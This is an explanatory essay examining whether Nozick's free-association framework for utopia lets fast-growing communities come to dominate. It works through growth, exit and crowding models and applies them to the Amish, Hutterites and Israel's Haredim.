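# Differential growth and selection among freely chosen communities

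## What is a free-association framework, and why might it favour communities that grow?

A free-association framework is a set of common rules under which people may form, join and leave communities that live by different values. The rules govern how communities treat one another and how individuals move between them, but do not prescribe a way of life. A monastery, a trading town and a commune without private property could all exist side by side under the same rules. The idea appeals to people who expect disagreement about the good life to last, because it lets people live by their own values without first having to agree.

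Communities under such rules will grow at different rates. Some will have more children, win more converts, settle more empty land, or save more of what they earn. Lasting differences in growth rates, called differential growth, change the mix of values in the whole population. Selection here means this change, whether or not anyone intends it. One can therefore object to the framework on the grounds that rules that prescribe no way of life may still let the fastest-growing values dominate in the future.

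### Nozick's framework

The best-known version comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *A Framework for Utopia*, the closing chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick begins with how much people differ. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Henry Ford, the Buddha and about thirty others, and finds it incredible that one kind of life could be best for each of them. He concludes that utopia will consist of many communities in which people lead different kinds of lives and no one may impose a vision of the good life on anyone else.

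A further argument for the framework is meant to hold even if one kind of society is best for everyone, because nobody knows enough to describe that society. Nozick distinguishes design devices, in which people work out the best society and build it to plan, from filter devices, in which they narrow down many candidates by elimination. Under the framework, members do the filtering themselves by trying communities and leaving or amending those they find defective, so one pattern comes to cover everyone only if everyone chooses it. Some communities empty out, others split, and others flourish, gain members and are imitated elsewhere.

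A community's internal rules can be far stricter than the rules between communities. Members may agree to limits on what they read or on their sexual conduct, and a small communist settlement may refuse to let anyone opt out of equal sharing. The central authority stops communities from invading or robbing each other, settles disputes they cannot settle peacefully, and enforces the individual's right to leave. Nozick equates this arrangement with the minimal state, which protects only life, liberty, property and contract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, the framework also protects communities' freedom to recruit, so they compete for members in something like a marketplace.

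Nozick admits that he leaves much unsettled, including what a departing member owes the community that paid for his education, and how to ensure that children learn about the alternatives when their parents' community would rather they did not. He also declines to predict where the process leads, remarking that only "a fool, or a prophet" would try to describe the communities after 150 years. The growth objection is roughly the sort of forecast he avoided, though a modest one, since it concerns only the direction in which the mix of communities shifts and not what they are otherwise like.

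Nozick's own account of filters gives the objection some support. He writes that the result of a filter depends on which qualities it selects against and on how new candidates arise. He has in mind qualities that members dislike, but a community can disappear even when all its members are content and nobody judges it defective. A celibate order that attracts no newcomers, for example, dies out within a lifetime. Nozick does point to one advantage over biological evolution, which cannot easily recover a discarded mutation. People keep records and can try an abandoned pattern again, though somebody must still want to do so.

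### Three kinds of utopian

Nozick distinguishes three kinds of utopians by how they would treat people who don't share their vision of the ideal society. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone into one pattern of community. Missionary utopians also want everyone to live in one pattern, but would use only persuasion. Existential utopians want their pattern to exist and be viable so that those who wish to live by it can, and they don't seek to convert or force anyone else.

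Existential utopians can support the framework wholeheartedly. Missionaries can also support it because they consider voluntary adherence crucial, though they will not much admire the variety that comes with it. Imperialists will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them.

Commentators differ on what the framework rules out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* takes it to disallow communities whose mission is to gain control of others. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, argues that this is a common misreading and that the ban covers only imperialistic behaviour. On this reading, people with imperial ambitions may keep them, found a community and govern it by their own principles, provided they force nothing on outsiders. Bader's reading fits Nozick's chapter better, since Nozick allows any community compatible with the framework's operation and gives the central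 authority the job of preventing invasion, but no mandate to inspect beliefs.

The framework prohibits only force, so communities may still hope to grow until they include everyone. An imperialist who renounces force can go on pursuing a world with a single way of life through sermons, large families and buying land. Missionaries also have a lasting reason to grow that existential utopians lack because, as Bader observes, they will not be fully satisfied while other people hold differing views.

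### Four ways for a community to grow

A community can gain ground on its neighbours through four growth channels, each of which has ordinary examples.

The simplest way for a community to grow is for its members to have children. If families in one village have six children and families in the next have two, and most of the children stay, the first village will soon be larger. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) cites research from 1953 on the Hutterites, a communal Christian sect opposed to birth control, whose women had nine children on average.

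Recruiting brings in people who were raised outside the community. A congregation that sends its members door to door and gives newcomers to town a meal and some company will gain members it would miss if it waited for people to find it.

Expanding into unclaimed territory means taking up land or other resources that nobody owns yet. For example, the younger children of a farming village might clear the woods past the last fence, doubling the village's fields.

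A community can accumulate wealth without gaining members. A cooperative that lives on half its income and invests the rest may own most of the shops on the street after thirty years. Nozick uses the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain to illustrate how someone can accumulate wealth without wronging anyone. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, a million fans each gladly pay 25 cents to watch him, and he ends up $250,000 richer.

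None of the four requires force, so Nozick's framework permits them all. It places one limit on claiming land and goods, which Nozick adapts from John Locke. Nobody's acquisitions may leave another person worse off, on balance, than if those resources had stayed unowned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that baseline as low, and Nozick thought market economies easily meet it. Under this rule, a newcomer who finds all the land taken but can earn a decent wage has no complaint.

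Recruiting best fits Nozick's idea of a filter, because a convert has compared two ways of life, however hastily, and chosen one. But births, land and savings can make one community grow relative to another even if their members never think about each other.

Expansionist values are those that lead their holders to seek more members, territory or resources, as an end or as a means. The term is not a criticism. A church that believes it has good news for everyone holds expansionist values, and so does a medical charity that wants to treat more patients next year. A pacifist settlement that buys the surrounding farms so that its neighbours will leave it alone is seeking territory as a means. A community can also grow without expansionist values if its members have many children because they love children.

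### The objection, step by step

With the channels in view, the objection can take the form of a short argument.

1. Communities differ in how fast they grow.
2. The differences follow partly from the communities' values.
3. Communities pass those values on to their children and recruits well enough for the differences to last.
4. The rules of the framework do not offset the differences.
5. So the mix of values shifts, over time, towards the values of the communities that grow.

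The first three premises are empirical, and may hold in one century but not the next, or for births but not for recruiting. The fourth concerns the rules, so it depends on what people decide they should be. If all four hold, the conclusion follows from the arithmetic of shares, though the size and speed of the shift depend on the numbers.

The second premise gives the shift its direction, because the same kind of value will keep gaining only where growth follows from values. A village on good soil may outgrow one on poor soil, whatever either believes. That also changes the mix of values, but more or less at random, and the next flood may change it back.

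The third premise is probably the easiest to doubt. Bostrom argues that a group's values persist only if their holders live on without changing their minds or pass their preferences on undiluted. If some descendants abandon the values, at least as many outsiders must adopt them. He worries about this for the values he wants to protect, but it applies just as much to expansionists. A sect that has nine children per family but loses seven of them to the surrounding towns mostly adds to the towns' population.

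The questions Nozick left open matter here because the more effectively an authority informs children of the alternatives and protects their exit, the harder it is for a community to turn births into lasting adherents. But Bader points out that Nozick would hold people to contracts that restrict their departure, which gives a community a lawful way to keep adults who have changed their minds.

Nozick adopts the fourth premise deliberately. He argues that no favoured distribution of wealth can last without continuous interference in people's lives, because free exchanges keep upsetting it. The same reasoning extends to membership. Somebody would have to keep correcting the choices of parents, converts and savers to hold every community at its present share of the population. The philosopher John Rawls answered the argument about wealth by saying that people can foresee taxes and transfers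 when they make their plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may not be enough, since an authority that keeps aiming at a pattern must keep adjusting its rules as circumstances change.

Still, leaving the differences alone is also a choice. Bostrom stresses that laws, institutions and other people's attitudes partly determine which types are fit. For example, letting parents educate their children entirely at home helps different communities than compulsory common schooling does. Whether lopsided results would make the rules unfair depends on whether neutrality concerns the rules' aims or their effects. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick holds that unequal results do not make rules unfair if the rules have an independent justification.

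The objection also reveals a gap in Nozick's idea of success. On Bader's reconstruction, an association is utopian if none of its members would rather belong to another one that they believe to be stable. This test depends only on people's preferences at each moment, not on how they came to have them. Suppose that after some centuries nearly everyone descends from, or has converted to, three or four fast-growing communities, and likes it there. The framework would pass the test as well as it did at the start. But the critic objects to who the inhabitants have come to be, which a measure of their contentment doesn't capture.

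### Dying out, and shrinking as a fraction

The five steps don't show that the shift would be bad. To judge that, it helps to distinguish a community's share, its fraction of the total, from its level, its absolute size, because the two can move in opposite directions. In a 1978 essay described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick noted that about 6 percent of Israeli adults had chosen to live on a kibbutz, a collective settlement. If the adult population had doubled while the kibbutzim kept the same number of members, their share would have dropped to 3 percent without anyone leaving.

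Bostrom draws a matching distinction between two senses of being outcompeted. His essay concerns a future in which minds can be copied and some agents care only about competitive success. He contrasts them with what he calls eudaemonic agents, who remain conscious and still do things for their own sake, such as joking, making art or raising children. In the first sense, the competitors gradually acquire all the eudaemonic agents' resources, and the eudaemonic agents become extinct. In the second, the eudaemonic agents survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up an ever smaller share of the population and control an ever smaller share of its wealth.

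Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the competitors use up space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. The loss is that the eudaemonic total is lower than it could have been, and the falling share is only a sign of this. Bostrom accepts this later in the essay, where he says that agents with no value in themselves could be beneficial on balance if they raised that total, even while reducing the eudaemonic fraction.

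Suppose a community owns 50 of the world's 100 units of resources, and later owns 50 of 600. If the other communities produced the extra 500 by their own work, it has lost nothing in Bostrom's sense. If the 500 were unclaimed and the others took them first, it has lost whatever part it would have taken, which might be 250.

Bostrom's reasoning applies to human communities only in a weaker form. The competitors he describes may have no experiences at all, or lead lives of unbroken drudgery, and hardly anyone would call that a good use of resources. The members of a fast-growing religious community, however, fall in love and tell jokes. Its neighbours may regret that the future will contain less of what they care about, but an outsider with no stake in either way of life might see no loss.

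A group with a small share can also lose what it already has. Bostrom doubts that the eudaemonic agents could keep their property forever against much more powerful competitors, who might take it or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. A framework that depends on common rules faces the same danger, because a community that has shrunk to a tiny part of the population relies on everyone else to keep enforcing those rules.

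## How does a difference in growth rates become dominance, and when does it stop?

How fast the mix of values shifts depends on the size of the gap between growth rates and how long it lasts. Two communities are enough to show the arithmetic.

### A constant gap

Suppose a fast community starts with F₀ members and grows at a constant rate a. Everyone else belongs to a slow community, which starts with S₀ members and grows at rate b. After t years the fast community has F₀ × exp(at) members and the slow one has S₀ × exp(bt), where exp is the exponential function that describes compound growth. Dividing the first by the second gives

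F/S = (F₀/S₀) × exp((a − b)t)

How fast the ratio of two communities' sizes changes depends only on the difference between their growth rates. If one grows by 3% a year and the other by 0.5%, the ratio changes as fast as it would if the first grew by 1% and the second shrank by 1.5%.

Suppose a community with 1% of the population grows 3% a year while the rest grows 0.5%. The ratio of the community to the rest starts at 1 to 99, so it must increase 99-fold for the two to be equal. That takes ln(99)/0.025 years, or about 184, where ln is the natural logarithm. The community reaches 10% of the population after about 96 years, 50% after 184, and 99% after 368.

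A small start delays this less than one might expect. If the community begins with one person in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, it reaches half the population after 368 years. It would take just as long if it began with one in a hundred but the gap in growth rates were half as large.

By year 184 in this example, the slow community has two and a half times as many members as at the start, although its share has dropped from 99% to 50%.

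Biologists write the same result as the replicator equation. Argasinski and Broom (2021), in *Towards a replicator dynamics model of age structured populations*, derive it by taking separate growth equations for each type and converting the numbers into fractions of the total. If q is a type's share, r its growth rate and r̄ the average growth rate of the whole population, then

rate of change of q = q × (r − r̄)

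With two communities, the faster-growing one's share of the population, q, rises at a rate of q(1 − q)(a − b), where a is its growth rate and b is the other's. If a is 2.5 percentage points a year higher than b, a community with 1% of the population gains about 0.025 percentage points a year, which a census might easily miss. At 50% it gains 0.625 points a year, about 25 times as much, and then its gains slow as the other community's share shrinks.

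The equation also covers any number of communities. The average growth rate rises as the faster-growing communities gain share, so a third community growing at 1.5% would gain share at first, while the average is still near 0.5%, and lose it once the average passes 1.5%. A moderately expansionist community therefore has only a temporary advantage if a more expansionist one exists. The same equation applies to wealth, with saving and investment returns in place of births and recruits.

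### What departures do

So far nobody has left. Now let a fraction d of the fast community move to the slow one each year, with nobody moving the other way. If s is the fast community's share, then

rate of change of s = s × [(a − b)(1 − s) − d]

The first term in the brackets is the gain from growing faster, which dwindles as the community takes up more of the population. The second is the loss from departures, which stays the same for each member. The two balance when

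s = (a − d − b)/(a − b)

This holds if a − d is greater than b. Otherwise the share falls towards zero. Growth rates of 3% and 0.5% give these outcomes:

| Members leaving each year | Fast community's long-run share | Fast community's growth after departures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 60% | 2% |
| 2% | 20% | 1% |
| 2.7% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 3.5% | 0% | −0.5% |

If 1% of the fast-growing community moves to its neighbour each year, the community takes about 379 years to reach half of the combined population, roughly twice as long as before, and it never gets past 60%. At 60%, both communities grow at 2% a year, and three quarters of the slow community's growth comes from these arrivals.

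In the table, the community's share falls to nothing when more than 2.5% of its members leave each year, but its membership keeps rising until departures exceed 3%. At 2.7%, for example, the community gains members while its share shrinks.

*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) examines the second threshold, counting by generation and following only mothers and daughters. If women in a high-fertility group have F daughters on average, a fraction p of those daughters keep to their mothers' ways, and nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever p × F is less than 1. A sect that has nine children per family and loses seven of them is exactly at this threshold, since 4.5 daughters times two ninths is 1.

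Arenberg and colleagues also let people switch in both directions. In their example, high-fertility women average 1.2 daughters, more than enough to replace themselves, and low-fertility women average 0.33. Daughters of high-fertility women have an 80% chance of being high-fertility themselves, while daughters of low-fertility women have a 25% chance. The high-fertility type ends up with about three quarters of the population because the low-fertility type has so few daughters, but both groups then shrink by a little over 1% a generation.

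The right to leave, which Nozick's framework guarantees, therefore matters a great deal to the objection. In this model, departures can stop a takeover even while the gap in growth rates stays large, without any authority taxing or capping anyone. But many members have to leave. At 2.5% a year, slightly more than half of any group of members will have left after thirty years.

Exit also means that selection favours growth after departures, a − d, so a community gains as much by cutting its departure rate by one point as by raising its growth rate by one point. The model doesn't distinguish between a community that reduces departures by being a pleasant place to live and one that does so by making sure that its members have no friends, savings or qualifications outside it.

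The 60% ceiling assumes that members keep leaving at the same rate however few outsiders remain, but they may not. Arenberg and colleagues describe a similar dispute among demographers. Preston and Campbell argued in 1993 that a population with inherited differences in fertility settles into a steady mix, and Lam replied that this conclusion came from their assumption of fixed switching rates.

Suppose instead that people leave because they meet outsiders, so that the departure rate is 1% a year when nearly everyone is an outsider and falls in proportion to the outsiders' share of the population. The effective growth gap is then 1.5 points instead of 2.5, and the faster-growing community reaches half the population after about 306 years and continues towards 100% rather than settling at an intermediate level. This assumption suits people who leave to marry an outsider, since they have to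 meet one first, but people who find a sect's rules unbearable will probably leave however few outsiders there are. Real departures are presumably a mixture of the two.

### Gaps that close, and values that children drop

Selection also stops if growth rates converge, and even slow convergence can greatly limit how much the faster-growing community gains. If the 2.5-point gap halves every 50 years, a community that starts at 1% never gets past 6%. It would approach half only if the gap took about 127 years to halve. The objection therefore depends heavily on the premise that differences last, since a lead that persists for a century or so may leave the mix of values much as it was.

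If both communities' growth rates fall by one percentage point, the ratio between their sizes changes just as before, so a general fall in growth is not enough to stop the faster-growing one from becoming dominant.

Rates can also converge because the slow communities speed up. Bostrom suggests that groups that expect others to outcompete them may cut back on the activities they value before anyone overtakes them. Selection between communities would then weaken, since all would grow at similar rates. This would hardly reassure the critic, because the slow communities would have survived by giving up part of what made them worth preserving.

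Selection can act on values only if people pass them on. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, a review of models, describes work by Kolk and colleagues in which children inherit preferences for large or small families. When inheritance is faithful, high fertility always dominates in the end, and small families last only if people keep inventing new ways of life that encourage them. Arenberg and colleagues show that fertility decline can last without this constant invention, even with only those two preferences, provided that enough children of large families choose small ones. The two results differ mainly because they assume different degrees of faithfulness, which has to be measured. A community can also keep its members while its values change, and the Price equation, a standard tool in evolutionary theory, separates this kind of change from selection.

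In the departure model, nearly everyone in the slow community eventually descends from people who left the fast one. Even if these leavers give up their community's beliefs, they may pass on a genetic predisposition to religion, a possibility Rowthorn (2011) examines in *Religion, fertility and genes*. He assumes that culture alone determines how many children people have, but that a gene makes its carriers more likely to become or remain religious. Religious people have more children, so the gene spreads among them, and those who abandon religion take it into the secular population. According to Collins, in *Heritability of religion and fertility*, the gene reaches most of the population within 20 generations even when half of those raised in the religion defect.

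If Rowthorn is right, departures can hold down a sect's membership without stopping selection for the temperament that draws people to it. Collins reports Rowthorn's speculation that this temperament might appear in secular life as conservatism and obedience to authority. But Rowthorn's model makes strong assumptions. It uses a single gene to represent whatever inherited influences there are, and, as *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating* points out, it assumes that believers have children only with other believers. The model shows that selection could continue among the leavers' descendants, but not how strong it would be.

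### Crowding

Selection can continue after the land is full and the total population stops growing. *Density games*, a paper on evolutionary game theory, gives the usual textbook set-up for the replicator equation, in which a variable death rate holds the total population constant. Crowding raises the death rate of every type by the same amount, so the gap between their growth rates doesn't change. The community that had been growing at 3% would still take 184 years to go from 1% to half of the population.

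Crowding may instead reduce births. Argasinski and Broom multiply every type's birth rate by the same factor, which gets smaller as the population approaches the largest size its environment can support. This shrinks differences in birth rates but leaves differences in death rates unchanged. Suppose both communities have a death rate of 1% a year and, when uncrowded, birth rates of 4% and 1.5%, which gives the same growth rates as before, 3% and 0.5%. If crowding scales down births until they only replace deaths, the shift slows but continues, and the fast community reaches half the population in about 344 years.

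A full world also makes the shift worse for the slow community, because one community can gain members only if another loses them. As the slow community's share drops from 99% to 50%, its membership also falls by about half.

Whether a fast-growing community comes to dominate depends on who bears the crowding it causes. If all communities draw on the same land, a fast-growing one leaves less for its neighbours. If each must live within its own territory, a community that grows too fast crowds only itself. Each eventually fills its land and stops growing, so shares of population come to match shares of territory. A framework that enforces property rights partly creates this arrangement, but communities can still buy land or claim what nobody owns, so they may start to compete by acquiring territory instead of by having children.

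### Exponential populations and polynomial resources

Settling space would provide more land, but too slowly to keep up with an unconstrained population, which grows exponentially. Bostrom notes that even if people could colonize in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow only polynomially, as a fixed power of time.

A settled region that spreads at a constant speed is a sphere whose radius is proportional to time, t, so its volume is proportional to t³. The volume therefore grows by 3/t a year, which is 3% in year 100 and 0.3% in year 1,000. Faster travel makes the sphere bigger but doesn't change these percentages. Between years 100 and 1,000, the volume grows a thousandfold, while a population that kept growing at 3% a year would multiply more than 500 billion times. Even at 0.5% a year, a population grows faster than the sphere after year 600.

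Exponential growth must therefore end, whatever anyone's values are. Bostrom expects that if biology or technology removed the present limits on reproduction, population would grow faster than the economy and average income would fall close to subsistence. But selection wouldn't end just because the total population stopped growing, just as it doesn't end with crowding, because communities that can live on less or displace others would still gain share.

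The outcome is different if each community can grow only as fast as its own frontier advances. Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, study populations in which a type of size x grows at the rate k × x^q, where k measures its ability to grow. If q equals 1, growth is exponential and the type with the highest k takes over. If q is less than 1, each type's growth slows relative to its size, and every type keeps a share above zero. The shares settle in proportion to k^(1/(1 − q)), regardless of the types' starting sizes.

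Karev and Koonin have self-copying molecules in mind, for which q is about one half. For a sphere that grows at its surface, q is two thirds, so the long-run shares are proportional to the cubes of the expansion speeds. If the frontiers of two communities never meet, one that expands twice as fast as the other ends up with eight ninths of the settled volume, and one that expands 10% faster ends up with 57%. A lasting advantage in speed therefore no longer pushes the slower community's share towards zero.

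This reassuring result depends on a simplification. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, object that under such a growth law a type's growth rate becomes infinite as the type becomes rare, so nothing can ever die out. A tiny colony's growth is limited by how fast its people can have children, even if it has plenty of frontier for its size. In the paper's more detailed model of the chemistry, strands of genetic material pair up with others of their own type and stop copying while paired, so each type's growth slows as it becomes common. Many types can coexist this way, though not an unlimited number.

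Adding one exponential type, which doesn't slow its own growth, changes the result. If the system then has room for more strands, that type takes all the extra room while the others stay at their old levels, even if it copies more slowly than they do. In a changeable environment, chance may then eliminate the others. Strands in a test tube are a loose analogy for communities, but the mechanism is general. The types coexisted because each limited its own growth, and a community that expands by buying out its neighbours or recruiting from them might escape that limit while the others remain bound by it.

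Bostrom finds a similar weakness in deliberate limits. A government could keep the mix of communities within its borders steady by taxing or restricting the fastest-growing ones. But unless those policies also maximized its output, he argues, rival powers that cared only about output would outgrow it, and selection would start again among governments. He concludes that only a world order with a single highest decision-making power, which he calls a singleton, could escape this selection, because it would have no outside competitors.

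## Do high-birth-rate communities take over open societies?

To overtake its neighbours through births alone, a community must have large families and keep most of its children for many generations. Few communities have managed both. The best-known candidates are the Amish and the Hutterites in North America and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) in Israel. Members of all three may legally leave their communities, though the countries they live in intervene more than Nozick's minimal state would.

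### The Amish and the Hutterites

The Amish are a Protestant group who travel by horse and buggy and keep somewhat apart from the people around them. According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*, about 421,200 of them lived in North America in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. Amish families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults. Few outsiders join, so almost all the growth comes from births.

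A woman with five children has about 2.5 daughters. If 85% of them stay, each woman has about 2.1 Amish daughters, and the community roughly doubles every generation. Elizabethtown College puts the doubling time at about 20 years. Growth since 2017 has been slightly slower, averaging 3.1% a year, which doubles the population every 22 years. In the latest year the Amish grew by only 2.5%, a rate that would double the population every 28 years, but a single year's figure may mean little because the college compiles its estimates from almanacs, newsletters and local informants.

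Amish retention may have improved over time. A comment on *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an article saying that 10–15% of young Amish have left in recent years, compared with perhaps 18–24% in the past. A rise in retention from 79% to 87% would raise growth by about a tenth per generation. Selection could produce such a change if the families least attached to Amish life left first, but so could better jobs within the community.

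The United States and Canada have roughly 380 million people, about 900 for every Amish person. If the rest of the population stayed the same size, the Amish would have to double nearly ten times to equal it. That would take about 200 years at the college's doubling time and about 275 at last year's growth rate.

Both figures assume that Amish life could continue unchanged on a vastly larger scale. The Amish founded 43 settlements in the past year, partly to find affordable farmland and specialized work off the farm. There are now about 100,000 Amish households, judging by the number and usual size of congregations. A community as large as the rest of the continent's population would have around 90 million households, and they could not all farm with horses. Most would need other work, which might bring them into closer contact with outsiders and make large families more expensive. The Amish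 also depend on roads, hospitals and markets that other people largely maintain, and they would have to do much of that work themselves.

Even very high fertility can fall, as it has among the Hutterites. The average recorded in 1953 was nine children per woman, enough for a group that lost nobody to more than quadruple in a generation. Hutterite women now marry later and have far fewer children, although the sect still holds its property in common. Land is one likely reason, since a colony that outgrows its farm must buy another for the members who move out. Even so, according to *Evolving towards God?*, Varsity's 2011 report on Rowthorn's work, he put the fertility of Hutterites, Amish and Haredim at three to four times the secular average.

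### Israel's Haredim

Of the three communities, only the Haredim are numerous enough to change a country's make-up within a lifetime. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2023* counts 1,335,000 of them, or 13.6% of the population, up from 750,000 in 2009. Their numbers grow by about 4% a year, doubling in about 18 years. Around 60% are under 20, compared with 31% of all Israelis, so their share would keep rising for decades even if their young people had families of ordinary size.

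Over the same period, the rest of Israel's population grew by about 1.6% a year. The gap of 2.5 percentage points matches the worked example in the previous section, but the Haredim start from nearly 14% of the population instead of 1%. If both rates held, they would become the majority in about 73 years, in the mid-2090s.

Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics projects that the Haredi share of the population will rise from 12% in 2019 to 32% in 2065, according to Israel National News, close to the 31% or so that constant growth rates would give. For 2050, the bureau projects 24.4%, while the Israel Democracy Institute's *Haredim in Israel 2050* gives 22%, based on newer administrative data.

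The Haredi Institute for Public Affairs, which researches the community, expects much slower change. It projects that Haredim will make up only 20–22% of Israelis in 2065, according to Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues*. The institute also counts fewer Haredim today, 1.26 million in late 2024, and puts their fertility at 6.1 children per woman, the lowest in 43 years. All Israel News' *Despite world-leading fertility, Israel’s demographic forecast shifts as ultra-Orthodox birthrates decline* summarizes a report with the same forecast for 2065. In that report, fertility fell from about 7.3 children per woman two decades ago to 6.2, and an estimated 13–14% of Haredim leave the community. The report attributes the lower fertility to housing pressures, living costs, greater attention to women's well-being and the growing number of Haredi women with higher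 education.

The lower forecast implies an average growth gap of about 1.5 points. At that pace, the Haredim would not become a majority until around 2150, and if the gap kept narrowing they might never become one. But a narrowing gap limits a community less when its starting share is large. In the earlier example, the gap began at 2.5 points and halved every 50 years, and the community that started at 1% stayed below 6%. With the same gap, a community that started at 13.6% would end up just short of half the population.

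Past forecasts give some idea of how far to trust these numbers. According to JTA's *Israel's demographic future* (2017), the bureau projected in 2012 that Israel would have 15.5 million people in 2059, including 4.5 million Haredim, and later raised the figures to 18 million and 5.25 million. The demographer Sergio DellaPergola, who helped oversee the later report, said the bureau had made a wrong assumption about the country's fertility. Yet the Haredi share was 29% in both versions. The Israel Democracy Institute published an older projection that the share would be 14% in 2024. That was about right by its own count but 1.5 points too high by the Haredi Institute's, so part of the disagreement is over who counts as Haredi.

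Government policy also affects Haredi growth, which makes Israel an imperfect test of what neutral rules would do. Only 54% of Haredi men have jobs, and many study in yeshivas (religious seminaries). The Israel Democracy Institute wants state support to be conditional on teaching core school subjects, serving in the military and working to full capacity. It estimates that, if present patterns continue, the average household's net contribution to the state (taxes minus benefits and services received) will fall by 2050 by an amount equal to about a quarter of the taxes households now pay. Haredi growth could therefore reduce the funds that help sustain it, unless Haredi men take more paid work.

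Policy affects retention too. Eitan Regev of the Haredi Institute told Ynet that the army had aimed its draft notices at Haredim who were working or in higher education, which deterred some young men from taking jobs. Schooling may also make leaving harder. Only 16% of Haredim qualify for Israel's school-leaving certificate, compared with 71% of the whole population, so many who leave have few qualifications. State-funded Haredi schools that teach core subjects alongside religion might change this. The share of Haredi boys attending them rose from 1% in 2014 to 8% in 2024, despite fierce opposition from prominent rabbis.

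One premise of the argument set out at the start was that the rules do not offset differences in growth. Israel's rules may even widen them. The Haredim can also influence those rules long before they become a majority, because their parties bargain over joining government coalitions.

### Does high fertility pass down the generations?

Forecasts that span many generations depend on how closely children resemble their parents. The religiosity gene in Rowthorn's model spreads faster when the difference in family size between religious and secular people is larger. Collins reports that if religious people have two or three times as many children as others, the population changes greatly within five to ten generations. If they have only 1.3 times as many, a rare gene may take several hundred generations to become predominant, which is longer than recorded history.

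The mechanism could therefore matter for sects like the Amish, but much less for ordinary churchgoers. Rowthorn draws a similar contrast in *Model predicts 'religiosity gene' will dominate society* (2011), a news report on his paper. He says that Amish births far outnumber departures, while Catholic and Anglican birth rates in Europe and North America are too low to replace the members those churches lose. He says these churches therefore rely on immigration to maintain their numbers.

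Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, leave religion aside and treat family size as partly genetic. Heritability is the fraction of the variation in a trait among people that comes from genetic differences. Twin and family studies in countries that have moved to small families usually estimate the heritability of fertility at between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page use 0.3.

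The United Nations method that they modify has fertility in such countries fluctuate around a long-run average. Collins and Page replace this with an equation that animal breeders use:

change in average fertility per generation = heritability × (average size of the family a child grows up in − average fertility)

The average child comes from a family with more children than the average family has, because big families contain more children. Suppose half of all families have one child and half have three. The average family has two children, but three quarters of all children grow up in a three-child family, so the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children. With a heritability of 0.3, average fertility rises in the next generation by 0.3 times the difference of 0.5, or 0.15 children.

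Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard statistical pattern for counts. The difference between the two averages is then always exactly one child, and fertility rises by 0.3 children every generation, whatever its present level. Their median projection for Europe at the end of the century is therefore 2.46 children per woman instead of 1.83, and they project a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion.

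Nothing in the equation stops the rise. Arenberg and colleagues object that it allows the number of children people want to change only through inheritance. They cite survey data from 48 mostly poorer countries. In all but two, women born in the late 1980s had fewer children on average by age 30 than women born in the early 1950s. When they divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence, fertility had fallen in every group, including those where it was highest.

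The two papers disagree mainly about whether culture will keep pushing fertility down. Collins and Page assume that no new shocks or ways of life will reduce fertility, though they acknowledge that such changes are plausible. But they argue that fertility could recover even with some changes, because the people whose descendants are multiplying have continued to have children despite contraception and careers for women. A new influence would have to differ in kind from these to affect them.

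Recent Haredi history gives some reason to doubt this. The Haredim resisted small families for decades, but their fertility has dropped by more than one child per woman in 20 years, and the suggested causes include familiar ones like education and the cost of housing. The decline in Hutterite fertility is another reason for doubt. Neither case shows that fertility will fall as far as it has elsewhere, however, and the Haredi rate of six children per woman is still about twice the Israeli average.

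The economist Tom Vogl finds some support for the mechanism Collins and Page describe. As average fertility approaches the replacement level, the link between parents' and children's family sizes strengthens, which counteracts further decline. Arenberg and colleagues reply that the link remains weak and that, in Vogl's data, inheritance has had only a small effect on overall fertility.

Most of this dispute is about whether the total population will grow, but the objection to free association is about each community's share of the population, which can keep changing even if every community shrinks. The objection therefore depends less on how far fertility falls overall than on whether it falls faster in the communities that now have the most children.

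### Will the religious inherit the earth?

The political scientist Eric Kaufmann gave the best-known forecast of such a shift in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010). He argued that strict believers have many more children than secular people and keep most of them in the faith, while moderate believers drift away from religion. Secularization should therefore slow down as fewer moderates remain to leave, and strict believers should eventually outnumber everyone else.

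Kaufmann's forecast has been most accurate for the strictest groups. The Amish have grown by nearly a third in nine years, and the Haredi share of Israel's population has risen from about 10% to about 13% since 2009. Only around 15% of the children raised in each group seem to leave, and both groups have enough children to offset a loss several times as large.

Among religious Americans as a whole, departures from religion have so far outweighed higher fertility. Arenberg and colleagues report that the share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019, although religious women had more children throughout. Completed fertility fell by about 20% among both religious and nonreligious women between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, so religious women kept their relative advantage, but it was too small to make up for the people who stopped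 being religious. In Finland, Kolk and Saarela (2024), in *Religion and Fertility*, find that people with no religious affiliation have fewer children, but the differences between denominations are modest.

A recent simulation supports Kaufmann's view. In *Composition Beats Collapse*, Galiani and Sosa (2025) use American and global data to model parents who try to pass on their identity to their children. In their simulation, groups with high fertility and high retention make up a growing share of the population until the total population grows again, and Islam becomes the world's largest religious tradition within ten generations.

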